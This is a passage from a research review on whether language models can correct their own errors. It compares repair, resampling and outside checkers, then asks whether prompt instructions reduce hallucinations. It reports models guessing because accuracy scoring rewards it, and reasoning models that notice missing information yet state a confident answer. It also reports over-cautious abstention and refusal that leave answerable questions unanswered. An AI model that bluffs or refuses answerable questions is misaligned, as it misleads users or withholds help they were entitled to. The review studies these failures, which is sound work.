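| Perfect selection from the ten attempts | 62.7 | 63.1 |

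With revision, VeriHarness scored more than six points above a single attempt for both models. Much of that advantage comes from its ten attempts and long investigation. It scored about three points above a model that had the same attempts, files and tools and could also revise.

Access to files and tools did little by itself to improve selection, as the model scored about the same as the best method that only read the attempts. VeriHarness added a procedure and a library of instructions for catching common mistakes, such as checking that a growth rate covers the years in its label. People wrote that library, so it also brings in knowledge from outside the model.

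In a further experiment, Opus 4.8 wrote its own library of guidance after seeing graded failures on practice tasks. On new tasks, the system scored 11.0 points higher with this library than with an empty one on one benchmark, and 5.7 points higher on another.

Errors that every attempt shared remained hard to find. In about 70% of those that VeriHarness missed, the model had confirmed a correct intermediate result, but the error was in a later step. VeriHarness's selections also captured only about 30% of the possible gain from choosing perfectly among the ten attempts. Jain found a similar figure for models without tools, although the tasks were very different.

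### Training models to correct themselves

The methods described so far leave the model unchanged. SCoRe, which Kumar and colleagues introduced in 2024, was an early attempt to train self-correction directly. It uses reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded outputs more likely, to improve how models check and revise their answers over several turns.

The examples a model learns from may explain why such training is useful. Tsui counted words that often introduce a correction, such as "wait" and "however", in several training datasets. The typical example contained none in five datasets of ordinary instructions and replies, but 30 and 170 in two large datasets of reasoning-model output. People who write or choose training examples tend to prefer polished answers, so their examples rarely include a mistake followed by its correction.

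To test this explanation, Tsui trained Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 reasoning examples. Its blind spot shrank by 76.0% on average. More than 98% of the examples were unrelated to mathematics, yet the blind spot also shrank on mathematics problems. The model had probably learned a general habit of correction rather than more mathematics.

#### Learning to repair one's own drafts

Luo and colleagues used *distillation*, in which a smaller "student" model learns from the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Usually the teacher solves the whole task, so the student trains on examples of the teacher checking its own drafts. But after training, the student must check drafts it wrote itself, which contain different mistakes from the teacher's.

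Their method lets the student work until it has a complete solution. The teacher, GLM-5.2, then takes over, checks the solution and repairs any faults. The researchers keep only the successful runs and train the student to imitate only the teacher's part. The table shows single-attempt success rates on TerminalBench 2.1.

| Student | Before training | After copying whole solutions | After copying checks and repairs |
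|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 26.6% | 27.7% | 36.3% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 46.4% | 55.1% | 63.3% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 38.2% | 45.3% | 49.8% |

Students trained with the new method scored 9.7 to 16.9 points higher than the untrained students. The new method used the same tasks and the same number of examples as training on whole solutions, so its advantage over copying them did not come from more data. A smaller test on the 9-billion-parameter student supports the explanation about drafts. That student reached 33.3% success after training on repairs of its own drafts and 29.2% after training on repairs of the teacher's drafts, though results varied by a few points between runs.

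Copying whole solutions also made the students worse at a different task, fixing problems in real software projects. Their scores on SWE-bench Verified, which tests this, fell by 6.4 to 25.9 points. The scores of students that had copied only checks and repairs changed by between −2.2 and +4.3 points.

Better correction accounts for only part of the improvement on TerminalBench. The three students gained 12.7 points on average, about 7.2 of them from work after the first complete solution. The other 5.5 came from better first solutions, even though the training had rewarded only imitation of what the teacher did after a first solution.

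## Does an outside checker help more than another attempt?

A checker can stop a wrong answer from reaching the user, trigger another attempt, and tell the model what went wrong. Many studies compare a model's first answer with the answer it gives after feedback. That comparison doesn't separate these three benefits, because a model that tries again without feedback will also succeed more often.

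Comparing repair with resampling helps to separate the effect of feedback from the effect of extra attempts. In resampling, the model tries again without feedback until an answer passes the checker. Repair adds the checker's report to the prompt, and usually the failed answer too. If both methods use the same checker and budget, the difference in their results shows whether the added text helped or did harm.

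### Self-critique compared with a sound checker

*On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) tested GPT-4 on four kinds of puzzle, with 100 problems of each. In Game of 24, the model combines four numbers to make 24. In graph colouring, it colours the points of a network so that no two connected points share a colour. In Blocksworld, it plans the moves that rearrange a set of blocks, and Mystery Blocksworld disguises the same task with unrelated words.

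GPT-4 either judged its own answers or received feedback from a sound checker, a program that accepts every right answer and rejects every wrong one. It had up to 15 rounds, and each prompt included all its earlier attempts and the feedback on them. When resampling, it received the same prompt each time. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Puzzle | First answer | Self-critique | Checker reports only "wrong" | Checker names the first error | 15 resampled attempts | 25 resampled attempts |
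|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5 | 3 | 36 | 38 | 28 | 42 |
| Graph colouring | 16 | 2 | 38 | 37 | 40 | 44 |
| Blocksworld | 40 | 55 | 60 | 87 | 68 | 72 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4 | 0 | 10 | 8 | 9 | 14 |

Self-critique lowered accuracy on three of the four puzzles. In a separate test, GPT-4 rejected 113 of 118 correct colourings, so a loop that relied on its judgement would discard nearly every right answer. The sound checker raised accuracy on all four puzzles, and most of the gain remained when the model received no feedback.

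Stechly and colleagues conclude that the amount of feedback often made little difference, but Blocksworld is a clear exception. There, naming the first faulty move raised accuracy from 60% to 87%, while 25 resampled attempts reached only 72%, possibly because the moves before the faulty one are still valid, so the model can keep them and replan from there.

Repair also processes more tokens with each round because, unlike resampling, it includes all earlier failed attempts and their feedback in the prompt. If every failed attempt and its feedback add the same number of tokens, 15 rounds process 0 + 1 + … + 14 = 105 times that number, not counting the original prompt or the new attempts.

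### Gains from outside tools in CorrectBench

*Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compares a wider range of methods. Its benchmark, CorrectBench, covers 11 correction methods and about 100 questions from each of seven datasets. The external methods use resources such as search engines and knowledge bases. The table shows percent accuracy, averaged over several models, for some of the methods and datasets.

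| Method | Outside help | HotpotQA | GPQA | GSM8K | MATH | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | No | 80.8 | 18.6 | 86.5 | 75.1 | 72.7 |
| Step-by-step prompt | No | 83.3 | 16.5 | 92.0 | 72.6 | 60.1 |
| Self-Refine | No | 85.5 | 40.7 | 91.7 | 81.8 | – |
| Chain-of-Verification | No | 83.0 | 37.4 | 92.2 | 79.3 | 77.0 |
| Reflexion without tools | No | 69.5 | 19.3 | 67.6 | 65.0 | – |
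| Reflexion with tools | Yes | 88.0 | 26.9 | 89.9 | 81.4 | – |
| RARR | Yes | 85.5 | 36.8 | 88.9 | 82.8 | 77.4 |
| RATT | Yes | 79.6 | 25.9 | 88.1 | 80.7 | 73.4 |

The most direct comparison is between Reflexion with and without tools. Tools raised its accuracy by 7.6 to 22.2 points on the six datasets where both versions ran. But without tools, Reflexion did worse than the plain prompt on five of those six, so much of the gain only made up for that loss. Reflexion with tools beat the plain prompt by only 2.3 to 8.3 points.

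Tie and colleagues report that external correction methods generally produced larger gains than intrinsic ones. That advantage depends heavily on the poor results of one intrinsic method, Reflexion without tools. Without that method, the other intrinsic methods average higher than the external ones on three of the seven datasets, including GPQA and GSM8K.

The plain prompt scored only 18.6% on GPQA, below the 25% expected from guessing. Part of the large gains on GPQA may therefore come from unreadable answers becoming readable.

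Combining several methods raised accuracy further but took more computation. Reasoning models gained little from added correction and took much longer. The step-by-step prompt was often competitive and used little computation, although it lost 12.6 points on the HumanEval programming problems. Neither baseline gives the model extra attempts, so these results can't show whether correction is better than resampling.

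### Repairing one failed proof with different prompts

Li and Li (2026) made that comparison with much tighter controls in *Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight*. They used Lean, a programming language for mathematical proofs. Its compiler accepts a proof only if every step follows, and otherwise reports an error.

Li and Li selected hard problems from MiniF2F, a collection of competition mathematics in formal notation. The selected problems had an average success rate of about 2% in screening. They tested Qwen3.6-27B, a general model, with its reasoning mode off on 167 problems, and DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a model specialized for proofs, on 137 of the same problems.

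For each problem, the researchers held constant one failed proof by the model and the compiler error it produced. They then varied what the prompt contained and sampled four new proofs from each version. A problem counted as solved if at least one of the four passed (pass@4).

| What the prompt contained besides the theorem | Qwen solved (of 167) | DeepSeek-Prover solved (of 137) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 15 | 29 |
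| Instruction to produce a correct, complete proof | 45 | 34 |
| Instruction and notice of an earlier failure | 33 | 35 |
| Instruction, notice and failed proof | 18 | 14 |
| Instruction, notice, failed proof and its error | 40 | 12 |
| Instruction, notice, failed proof and a similar error from another problem | 27 | 12 |
| Instruction, notice and the correct error only | 41 | 30 |
| Instruction, notice and a similar error from another problem only | 47 | 32 |
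| Instruction, notice and a failed proof of another theorem | 42 | 33 |

The resampling baseline is the prompt with only the instruction, and the repair prompt adds the model's failed proof and the correct error. Qwen solved 45 problems by resampling and 40 by repair. This difference of 3.0 percentage points could be chance, since the 95% interval runs from 8.4 points in favour of resampling to 2.4 in favour of repair. DeepSeek-Prover solved 34 by resampling and 12 by repair, a clear difference of 16.1 points (interval 10.2 to 22.6).

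The first row shows that the apparent benefit of repair depends heavily on the baseline. Compared with giving Qwen only the theorem, adding one sentence that asked for a correct, complete proof helped it solve 30 more problems without any feedback, while repair seemed to help it solve 25 more.

#### The effect of the failed proof and its error

Adding the failed proof to the instruction and notice cut the number of solved problems from 33 to 18 for Qwen and from 35 to 14 for DeepSeek-Prover. A failed proof of another theorem had no such effect, so the loss came from including the model's own attempt at the same problem, not just from the extra text.

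When the prompt included the failed proof, adding the error message for that proof raised the number of problems Qwen solved from 18 to 40. A message of similar type and length from another problem raised it only to 27, so the content of the message mattered. When the prompt left out the failed proof, the correct message helped no more than a wrong one, perhaps because it referred to details of a proof that Qwen couldn't see.

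Qwen recovered mostly from one kind of mistake. Fifty of its failed proofs used syntax from Lean 3, an obsolete version that the current compiler rejects. On these problems, adding the error message raised the number solved from 8 to 25. On the other 117, the number rose from 10 to 15, which could be chance.

In 18 of DeepSeek-Prover's failed proofs, the error messages flagged unknown names that had all been valid in an older version of Lean's mathematics library. The messages identified the obsolete names but not their replacements, which the model may not have known.

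#### Copying the failed proof

DeepSeek-Prover reproduced its failed proof exactly in 60.8% of new samples when that proof was in the prompt, and Qwen did so in 16.6%. These rates fell to 1.6% and 0.6% when the prompt instead contained a failed proof of another theorem. An exact copy fails again, so it wastes an attempt. DeepSeek-Prover's four samples contained an average of 2.2 distinct proofs with the failed proof in the prompt and 3.9 without it.

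Showing Qwen the correct error message reduced its exact copying to 11.4%, but the share of near-copies barely changed. Qwen apparently still edited the old proof, but its edits worked more often. Copying may not explain the whole loss, and Li and Li don't claim that it does. On the problems without Lean 3 syntax, Qwen copied its failed proof almost as often, but seeing that proof only reduced the number solved from 12 to 10.

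### Sixty-four attempts and equal token budgets

Because repair might need several rounds to help, Li and Li gave each model up to 64 attempts on a separate set of 11 problems, with ten runs per problem. Repair prompts included recent failed attempts up to a length limit. The table gives the percentage of runs that succeeded. For resampling, it instead gives pass@64, which Li and Li estimated from 640 samples per problem.

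| What the model saw after a failure | Qwen | DeepSeek-Prover |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the failure (resampling) | 62.8% | 75.3% |
| Failed proofs | 22.7% | 24.5% |
| Failed proofs and their errors | 44.5% | 24.5% |
| Failed proofs and similar errors from other problems | 20.9% | 22.7% |
| Correct errors only | 63.6% | 67.3% |
| Similar errors from other problems only | 57.3% | 81.8% |

With the correct error messages, Qwen's repair scored 18.3 points below resampling. The interval runs from 41.8 points below to 5.3 above, so 11 problems were too few to rule out a small advantage for repair. DeepSeek-Prover's repair scored 50.7 points below resampling, with an interval from 34.5 to 66.4 points below.

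Correct error feedback still helped Qwen repair its proofs, raising its success rate by 23.6 points over similar but wrong feedback (interval 12.7 to 35.5). A company that tested only these two versions could reasonably conclude that good feedback works, but miss that discarding the failed proofs might work better.

Qwen's repair solved slightly more runs than resampling after four attempts (25.5% compared with 23.8%), but fewer after 16 (36.4% compared with 45.6%). Even when given the correct errors, Qwen exactly repeated an earlier proof in 65.7% of its repair attempts. Long, unsuccessful runs contribute most to that figure, but it never repeated a proof exactly when the prompts contained only errors.

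Giving both methods the same number of attempts also favours repair, because repair prompts are much longer. Qwen's repair attempts averaged about 9,100 input tokens, compared with 115 for a fresh attempt. Li and Li therefore also compared the methods at equal token budgets.

| Token budget per run | Model | Resampling success | Repair minus resampling, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
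| 200,000 input and output tokens | Qwen | 63.1% | −25.9 | −50.4 to −2.4 |
| 200,000 input and output tokens | DeepSeek-Prover | 89.9% | −73.5 | −89.8 to −53.5 |
| 20,000 output tokens | Qwen | 35.9% | −0.4 | −19.2 to +17.7 |
| 5,000 output tokens | DeepSeek-Prover | 41.0% | −28.2 | −43.0 to −15.2 |

At Qwen's average token use per attempt, 200,000 tokens allow 18 or 19 repair attempts or 71 fresh ones. Qwen's result at that limit is less certain than the interval suggests, because an exact test gives a 6.6% probability of a difference this large by chance. When only output tokens are counted, which favours repair most, the two methods perform equally well for Qwen.

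These results cover two fairly small models that received whole failed attempts. Li and Li note that Requena and colleagues (2026) found the opposite with a system that paired frontier models with a library search and managed what stayed in the prompt. In that system, iterative refinement was cheaper and needed fewer samples than repeated single attempts. Repair may therefore work better with stronger models or a carefully edited history.

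### Placebo feedback in code repair

*Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (Olausson et al., 2024) had already found that, after accounting for the compute used for repair, the gains were modest, varied across models and benchmarks, and were often no better than those from independent samples. Two projects from 2026 looked for the cause by adding a placebo, text that replaces the feedback but contains no useful diagnosis.

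Verma (2026) tested three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder on 378 short Python tasks in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, allowing up to eight retries after a failure. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved.

| After a failed program | 1.5B model | 3B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retry | 56.6% | 59.8% | 70.9% |
| Resampling | 74.9% | 77.8% | 82.0% |
| Failed program and a bare failure notice | 68.8% | 70.9% | 80.2% |
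| Failed program and test output | 68.8% | 73.5% | 81.0% |
| Failed program, test output and a written diagnosis | 68.8% | 74.3% | 82.8% |

For the smallest model, repair with test output gained 12.2 points over no retry, but resampling gained 18.3, so repair was 6.1 points worse than resampling. The test output had no detectable advantage over the bare notice at any model size. Asking the model to diagnose the failure first reduced copying, but it used 2.5 to 5.5 times as many output tokens as resampling and was never significantly better.

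The harm was smaller for models with better first attempts. Across six configurations from two model families, the harm from seeing the failed program with only a notice of failure ranged from 13.8 points, for a model that solved 20% of tasks at first, to 1.9 points, for one that solved 71%. Staying close to a first attempt does less harm when that attempt is nearly right. These results suggest that stronger models may lose little from repair, though six configurations are too few to establish a general rule.

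İşcan (2026), in *Falsification, Not Exposure*, tested three even smaller models, each only on problems it had failed in all eight earlier attempts, for a total of 290 model-problem pairs. The models solved 26 of these by resampling and 8 when they saw only their failed code. They again solved 26 when the prompt also reported facts from running the code, but only 11 when generic bullet points in the same layout replaced those facts.

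The content of the feedback helped in this experiment, unlike in Verma's, but it only offset the harm from showing the failed code. Its advantage over generic bullet points reversed in a small additional sample, so it may not hold on other problems. İşcan also warns that a tie of 26 to 26 doesn't prove the two methods are equally good.

### Feedback from a model that knows the answer

Compiler errors and test results may be too terse. *Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested feedback that was close to ideal. A solver model answered a question, and GPT-4.1 mini explained what was wrong with each incorrect answer. GPT-4.1 mini was given the correct answer and, where one existed, a full worked solution. A filter masked the final answer if it appeared in the feedback. The solver had up to ten rounds, with access to all its earlier attempts.

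The solvers were three Llama models and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with and without extended reasoning. The nine tasks included mathematics, science and factual questions. Detailed feedback helped much more than feedback that said only that the answer was wrong. With detailed feedback, Llama 4 Maverick reached 73.3% on AIME mathematics problems, 26.7 points more than with the minimal feedback, and 96.5% on GPQA, a gain of 10.6 points.

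Even so, every solver stopped improving below its target, the accuracy it would have reached by using all the feedback correctly. The best models remained 15 to 25 points short on AIME and 3 to 8 short on GPQA. On a task that applied the rules of base-16 multiplication to ordinary numbers, no model exceeded 20% accuracy.

For four of the tasks, the researchers had another model, o4-mini, classify the errors Claude still made after ten rounds. It attributed 63% to 100% of them to Claude failing to use clear, accurate feedback, and most of the rest to faulty feedback. In a sample that people also labelled, o4-mini agreed with them 96% of the time.

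On multiple-choice questions, a solver that never repeated a rejected option would eventually reach the right one, but these solvers often returned to the same one or two choices. In another test, a program generated 25 answers per round and removed those the checker had already rejected. This improved accuracy over having the model only read about the rejections, though still not to the target.

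These scores depend on oracle labels. The main experiment also didn't test resampling, so it can't show whether the feedback was worth using instead of another attempt.

### What produced the gains in ReFlect

*ReFlect* (Huang, 2026) reports gains that seem to contradict these mixed results. Its program classifies each problem, sends it to a suitable tool and retries if the output has the wrong format. Across five kinds of task, the program raised the average score of six models by 7 to 29 points compared with answering directly.

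Much of this gain came from sources other than feedback. One tool uses ordinary code to work out household action plans and, according to Huang, never calls the model. For Qwen2.5-72B, that tool added 7.5 points to the overall score, but the average over the other tasks fell slightly, leaving a net gain of 6.6 points. Scores on those plans still ranged from 34% to 49% across models, which is hard to explain if the tool doesn't use the model.

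ReFlect also reports scores of 82% to 87% on SWE-bench, a set of real software bugs, compared with zero for direct answers. But these scores measure whether a proposed fix has a valid format, not whether it fixes the bug. Without the two specialised tools for plans and software fixes, a pair of 70-billion-parameter models using ReFlect averaged 28.9%, compared with 26.9% for direct answers on a different server set-up. That difference is too small and too poorly controlled to show that ReFlect's checks improve accuracy.

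Nine of the checks Huang tested failed, accepting between 76% and 98% of wrong answers. They included a model's own judgement, a second model and a linter, which is a program that looks for formal faults. A check outside the model can therefore be useless if it tests the wrong property.

### Choosing the answer that passed

Sampling more answers produces more right ones, but it doesn't show which ones are right. When Stechly and colleagues sampled 15 answers per problem and took the most common one, accuracy was almost the same as with the first answer alone. Using a sound checker instead of voting raised accuracy from 6% to 28% on Game of 24, from 14% to 40% on graph colouring, from 42% to 68% on Blocksworld, and from 4% to 9% on Mystery Blocksworld. Voting worked poorly partly because the puzzles have many valid solutions, so different right answers split the vote.

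The checker's own errors limit how reliable the chosen answer is. Suppose that each attempt is right with probability *q*, and that the checker accepts a right answer with probability *s* and a wrong one with probability *f*. If the system stops at the first accepted answer, the probability that this answer is right is

*qs* / (*qs* + (1 − *q*)*f*).

The formula doesn't include the number of attempts. More attempts make the system more likely to accept an answer, but they don't make the accepted answer more reliable. The table assumes that the checker accepts every right answer.

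| Chance that an attempt is right | Checker accepts no wrong answers | Accepts 1% of wrong answers | Accepts 5% | Accepts 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 99% | 95% | 83% |
| 10% | 100% | 92% | 69% | 36% |
| 1% | 100% | 50% | 17% | 5% |

A checker's approval is weak evidence when most attempts are wrong, as with the agents that tested their own work. When GPT-4 judged Game of 24 solutions, it accepted 79% of right ones and about 10% of wrong ones. Only 5% of its own first answers were right, so at those rates, about 29% of the first answers it approved would be right.

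Lean comes close to accepting no wrong answers. Li and Li also rebuilt every submission from the original theorem, so a model couldn't pass by proving an easier statement, and they rejected proofs that left a step unfinished. But their checker also rejected all 6,360 attempts on thirty of the theorems, whether or not the proofs were correct, because those theorems used notation that the current Lean library can't parse. Removing those theorems didn't change the conclusions, but in a working system, such a fault would use up the whole budget on every affected request.

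## Do instructions and self-questioning reduce factual errors?

For most factual questions, such as those about a drug or a politician, no program can immediately reject a false answer the way the Lean compiler rejects an invalid proof. Many chatbot developers therefore try to prevent errors with a sentence in the prompt. That sentence can only change how the model uses what it learned in training, whether it answers, and whether it accepts the user's assumptions, because it adds no facts.

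Developers mostly use four kinds of instruction: a demand for accuracy, permission to abstain, a warning that the question may contain a false premise, and a request to reason or check before answering. Several of these work partly by making the model answer less often, so their error rates need to be read alongside the share of questions answered.

### How abstention lowers the error rate

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 60 right. If an instruction then makes it abstain on 30 of the 100, the effect depends on how many of those 30 it had answered incorrectly.

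| Behaviour | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Wrong, of all questions | Wrong, of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers everything | 60 | 40 | 0 | 40% | 40% |
| Abstains on 30 it would have got wrong | 60 | 10 | 30 | 10% | 14% |
| Abstains on 25 it would have got wrong and 5 right | 55 | 15 | 30 | 15% | 21% |
| Abstains on 30 at random | 42 | 28 | 30 | 28% | 40% |

In the second row, the error rate falls by three quarters, but the model gives no more right answers. Even abstaining at random lowers the error rate per question, from 40% to 28%, but each answer the user receives is still as likely to be wrong. A fair test therefore also measures the share of given answers that are wrong and the number of right answers lost.

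Ordinary accuracy does not show any of this, because it gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention. By that measure, the model in the third row is worse than the one that answers everything. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proves that guessing always has a higher expected score than abstaining under this scoring, because whatever the model's uncertainty, at least one possible answer has some chance of earning the point and an abstention has none.

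A penalty for wrong answers changes the incentive. If a wrong answer costs *w* points and an abstention costs nothing, an answer with probability *p* of being right has an expected score of *p* − (1 − *p*)*w*. This is positive only when

*p* > *w* / (1 + *w*).

With a penalty of 1, the model should answer when it is more than 50% sure, and with a penalty of 3, when it is more than 75% sure. The four rows of the table would get 20, 50, 40 and 14 points with a penalty of 1, so the two models that abstain selectively would score highest.

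OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a web page with the same title as the paper, compares two models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong and abstained on 52%. The older model was slightly more accurate across all questions, but about 76% of the answers it gave were wrong, compared with 54% of the newer model's. The newer model was therefore abstaining selectively, though most of the answers it gave were still wrong.

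Two models can also have the same accuracy but very different error rates. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), a benchmark of knowledge about people, places and other entities, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each described the right entity in 38.8% of their responses. Llama was wrong in 30.0% of cases and Gemma in 58.7%, because Llama abstained far more often. But caution can leave many questions unanswered. On the same benchmark, GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined to answer about half of the questions.

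### Demanding accuracy

An instruction such as "be accurate" could help when the model has learned the right fact but would otherwise give a more familiar or agreeable answer. It can't supply a fact the model never learned.

In *Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare*, Kim and colleagues (2025) used the Med-HALT benchmark to test a system prompt that discouraged invented content. The benchmark includes exam questions, nonsensical questions, and requests for the title of a paper given its database number. The prompt told models, for example, to act as a knowledgeable medical expert and avoid making assumptions. Scores improved noticeably for some models, particularly o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, and often improved further when the prompt also asked for step-by-step reasoning.

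This is only modest evidence that demanding accuracy helps. The system prompt combined an expert role with a warning against assumptions, so either could have caused the gain. Kim and colleagues caution that earlier research found little consistent benefit from expert roles on objective tasks. Med-HALT's scoring also does little to discourage guessing. It deducts a quarter of a point for a wrong answer, so by the formula above a guess is worthwhile if its chance of being right is over 20%, and a random choice among four options has a 25% chance.

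The large gain from one added sentence in Li and Li's Lean experiment is a poor guide to how much instructions reduce factual errors, because that sentence also specified what the model should produce. Most factual questions already make clear what kind of answer is needed, so such a sentence would add less.

### Giving permission to abstain

Permission to abstain changes what the model does when it is unsure. Its value depends on whether the model's uncertainty matches its actual errors.

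In a small test, *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) gave three older models 100 questions without the evidence needed to answer them and instructed the models to abstain when evidence was missing. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini abstained on all 100, while GPT-3.5-turbo abstained on 62. A separate test of 50 items is more informative because it mixed answerable and unanswerable questions, whereas a model that always abstained would have scored 100 on the first test. In the mixed test, the same kind of instruction reduced errors to zero for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, but both models also declined 10% of the questions they could have answered.

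Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger test, *AbstentionBench*, which gave 20 models more than 35,000 questions that have no definite answer. Some leave out a necessary detail, such as the dog's weight in a question about a dog's dose of medicine. Others concern unknown facts, matters of opinion, events after the model's training or things that never happened. The benchmark counts a reply as an abstention if it expresses uncertainty, asks for clarification or points out the problem.

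The main measure was *abstention recall*, the share of these questions on which the model abstained. With no special instruction, the best model, Qwen2.5 32B, reached 71%. Model size made little difference, as Llama 3.1 reached 66% with 8 billion parameters and 68% with 405 billion.

Kirichenko and colleagues then added a long system prompt. It told the model "don't provide a guess and respond 'I don't know'" when a question lacked enough evidence, and it told the model to ask for clarification when a question was nonsensical, vague or mistaken. Recall rose for both standard and reasoning models, with no significant loss of *precision*, the share of abstentions that were appropriate. The prompt also covered opinions, stereotypes and the model's knowledge cutoff, so the test can't show which instruction raised recall. An LLM judge identified abstentions and agreed with people on 88% of a sample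 of replies.

High precision on such a benchmark may not carry over to ordinary use. Suppose a model abstains on 70% of unanswerable questions and 5% of answerable ones. If half of all questions are unanswerable, 93% of its abstentions are appropriate. If only one question in 20 is unanswerable, the figure drops to 42%, so most users who see "I don't know" could have had an answer.

#### Tests on newer models

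*Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) tested eight recent models on multiple-choice questions about Arctic science and allowed them to abstain. In one version of each question, the researchers replaced the correct option with another wrong one. A model that can tell when no option is right should abstain much more often on that version.

Abstention rates varied widely between models but changed little when the correct answer was removed. When the correct answer was available, ChatGPT 5.6 Terra never abstained, the Claude models abstained on 36% to 49% of questions, and ChatGPT Astra abstained on 63%. Removing it raised abstention rates by 1.5 to 11.1 percentage points, about 5 on average. The increase was statistically significant only for ChatGPT Astra and Claude Fable 5.1.

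Some abstentions on the original questions may have been sensible, because a model that doesn't know the answer has good reason to decline even when the right option is present. But most of the variation came from each model's general willingness to answer. An instruction that makes a model more cautious may only lower that willingness, which removes right answers along with wrong ones.

The effect of an instruction's wording can vary greatly between models. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) compared different abstention clauses on questions that involve images. Claude Sonnet 4.5 handled 52.8% of unanswerable questions correctly with one clause and 75.7% with another, while its accuracy on answerable questions fell slightly, from 66.2% to 63.8%. GPT-5 scored about 59% on the unanswerable questions with either clause. When several copies of Claude worked in sequence, they handled 90.7% of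 the unanswerable questions correctly, but their accuracy on the answerable ones was only 46.2%.

### Warning about a false premise

A question can contain a false premise. *AbstentionBench* gives the example "Do leopards with wings fly faster than birds?" Any current model has presumably learned that leopards have no wings, but it may still answer the question as asked. Asked when George Orwell wrote *The Adventures of Tom Sawyer*, OLMo 7B replied that he began in 1938 and finished in 1939. A warning about false premises could help because the model may already have learned the facts it needs to reject them.

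An invented name is harder to catch, since the model has learned nothing that directly contradicts it. The model has to treat having no memory of the name as a reason for doubt.

In 2025, Omar and colleagues at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital system, gave six models short patient cases that each contained one invented detail, such as a blood test called "serum neurostatin" or a sign called "cardiac spiral sign". They counted an error when a model accepted the detail and elaborated on it. According to HealthDay's *AI chatbots easily misled by fake medical info*, error rates ranged from 50% to 82% across the models.

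The researchers then repeated the test with a short added instruction. They warned the models that the information might be inaccurate and told them to use only clinically validated information and to acknowledge uncertainty instead of speculating. The models accepted the invented detail in 44% of cases on average, down from 66%, as Medical Economics (2025) reports. This is a large improvement for one added instruction, but the error rate is still high. Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds* calls for tools that can detect dubious input and for continued human oversight.

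The caution combined a false-premise warning with a demand for accuracy and permission to express doubt, so the 22-point fall can't be attributed to the warning alone. The error rates also cover only cases with an invented detail, so they don't measure how often the caution would make a model question a real but unusual test, which could be just as harmful in a hospital.

The cases were artificial too. *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine*, a review of this kind of research, classes the study as not mimicking real clinical use, because it deliberately misrepresents information. A real record is more likely to contain a misspelling or a mistaken result than a test that doesn't exist. An average error rate also counts all inventions equally. Allaf and Ozcan (2026), in *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, point out that a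 doctor acting on an invented treatment protocol is quite different from a doctor relying on an invented citation.

More recent models can respond much more strongly to a warning, at least on a related task. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) gave models that control robots a range of flawed requests, including contradictory and physically impossible ones. A defensive prompt raised the average abstention rate from about 12% to 82% for GPT 5.4 Mini and from 19% to 92% for Gemini Robotics ER 1.6. Giving the models worked examples instead raised it to 71% for GPT and 93% for Gemini. These rates probably overstate what a warning would achieve in the medical cases, because an invented blood test looks much like a real one and is harder to spot than a contradiction within a request. They also don't measure how often the prompt would stop a robot from carrying out a reasonable request.

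### Asking for reasoning before the answer

Reasoning before answering lets a model recall relevant facts and combine them. It should help most when the model has the facts but would otherwise draw the wrong conclusion from them.

The medical results fit this explanation. Kim and colleagues added the sentence "Let's think step by step" to each question and found significantly fewer errors in 86.4% of their comparisons, which covered 11 models and seven tasks. Gemini-2.5 Pro's error rate fell from 12.4% to less than 3%. Doctors who examined the remaining errors attributed 64% to 72% of them to faulty reasoning about causes or the order of events, rather than missing knowledge. Extra reasoning can help much less when a question depends on one obscure fact, such as which paper has a given database number.

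*AbstentionBench* appears to show the opposite. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models, each with the ordinary model it was trained from. Average abstention recall was 46% for a distilled DeepSeek R1 versus 66% for Llama 3.3 70B, and 43% for s1.1 versus 71% for Qwen2.5 32B. The "24%" drop in the abstract is the average of these two differences, 20 and 28 percentage points.

In one case, the whole question was "How many bolts in total does it take?" The s1.1 model assumed it was about the Golden Gate Bridge and answered 1,000,000. In other cases, a model noted in its reasoning that information was missing but still gave a definite figure as its final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise found that reasoning models internally register that a problem has no solution but often fail to say so.

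Part of the drop may come from the test procedure. After at most 4,000 tokens of reasoning, the researchers inserted the words "Final Answer" and had the model continue, which could make a definite reply more likely. OpenAI's o1, which they ran through its normal interface, had a recall of 66%, close to GPT-4o's 69%. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* reports that o1-preview and o1-mini declined obscure factual questions more often than GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini did. Reasoning may therefore help a model detect that it lacks a fact, even if it doesn't help with a question that lacks a necessary detail.

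The effect of reasoning also depends on whether it comes from a prompt or from training. In *CLEAR* (2026), which tested 17 models on medical questions, asking for step-by-step reasoning improved abstention in most models, and improved it more than accuracy. Training often rewards only right answers, which encourages guessing, as ordinary accuracy scoring does. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect this is why abstention declined in Tülu, a series of open models, after such a training stage, though the average decline was only one or two points.

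Rewarding models in training for saying "I don't know" can reduce their incentive to guess. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that a moderate reward significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of accuracy, particularly in larger models.

### Checking a draft with separate questions

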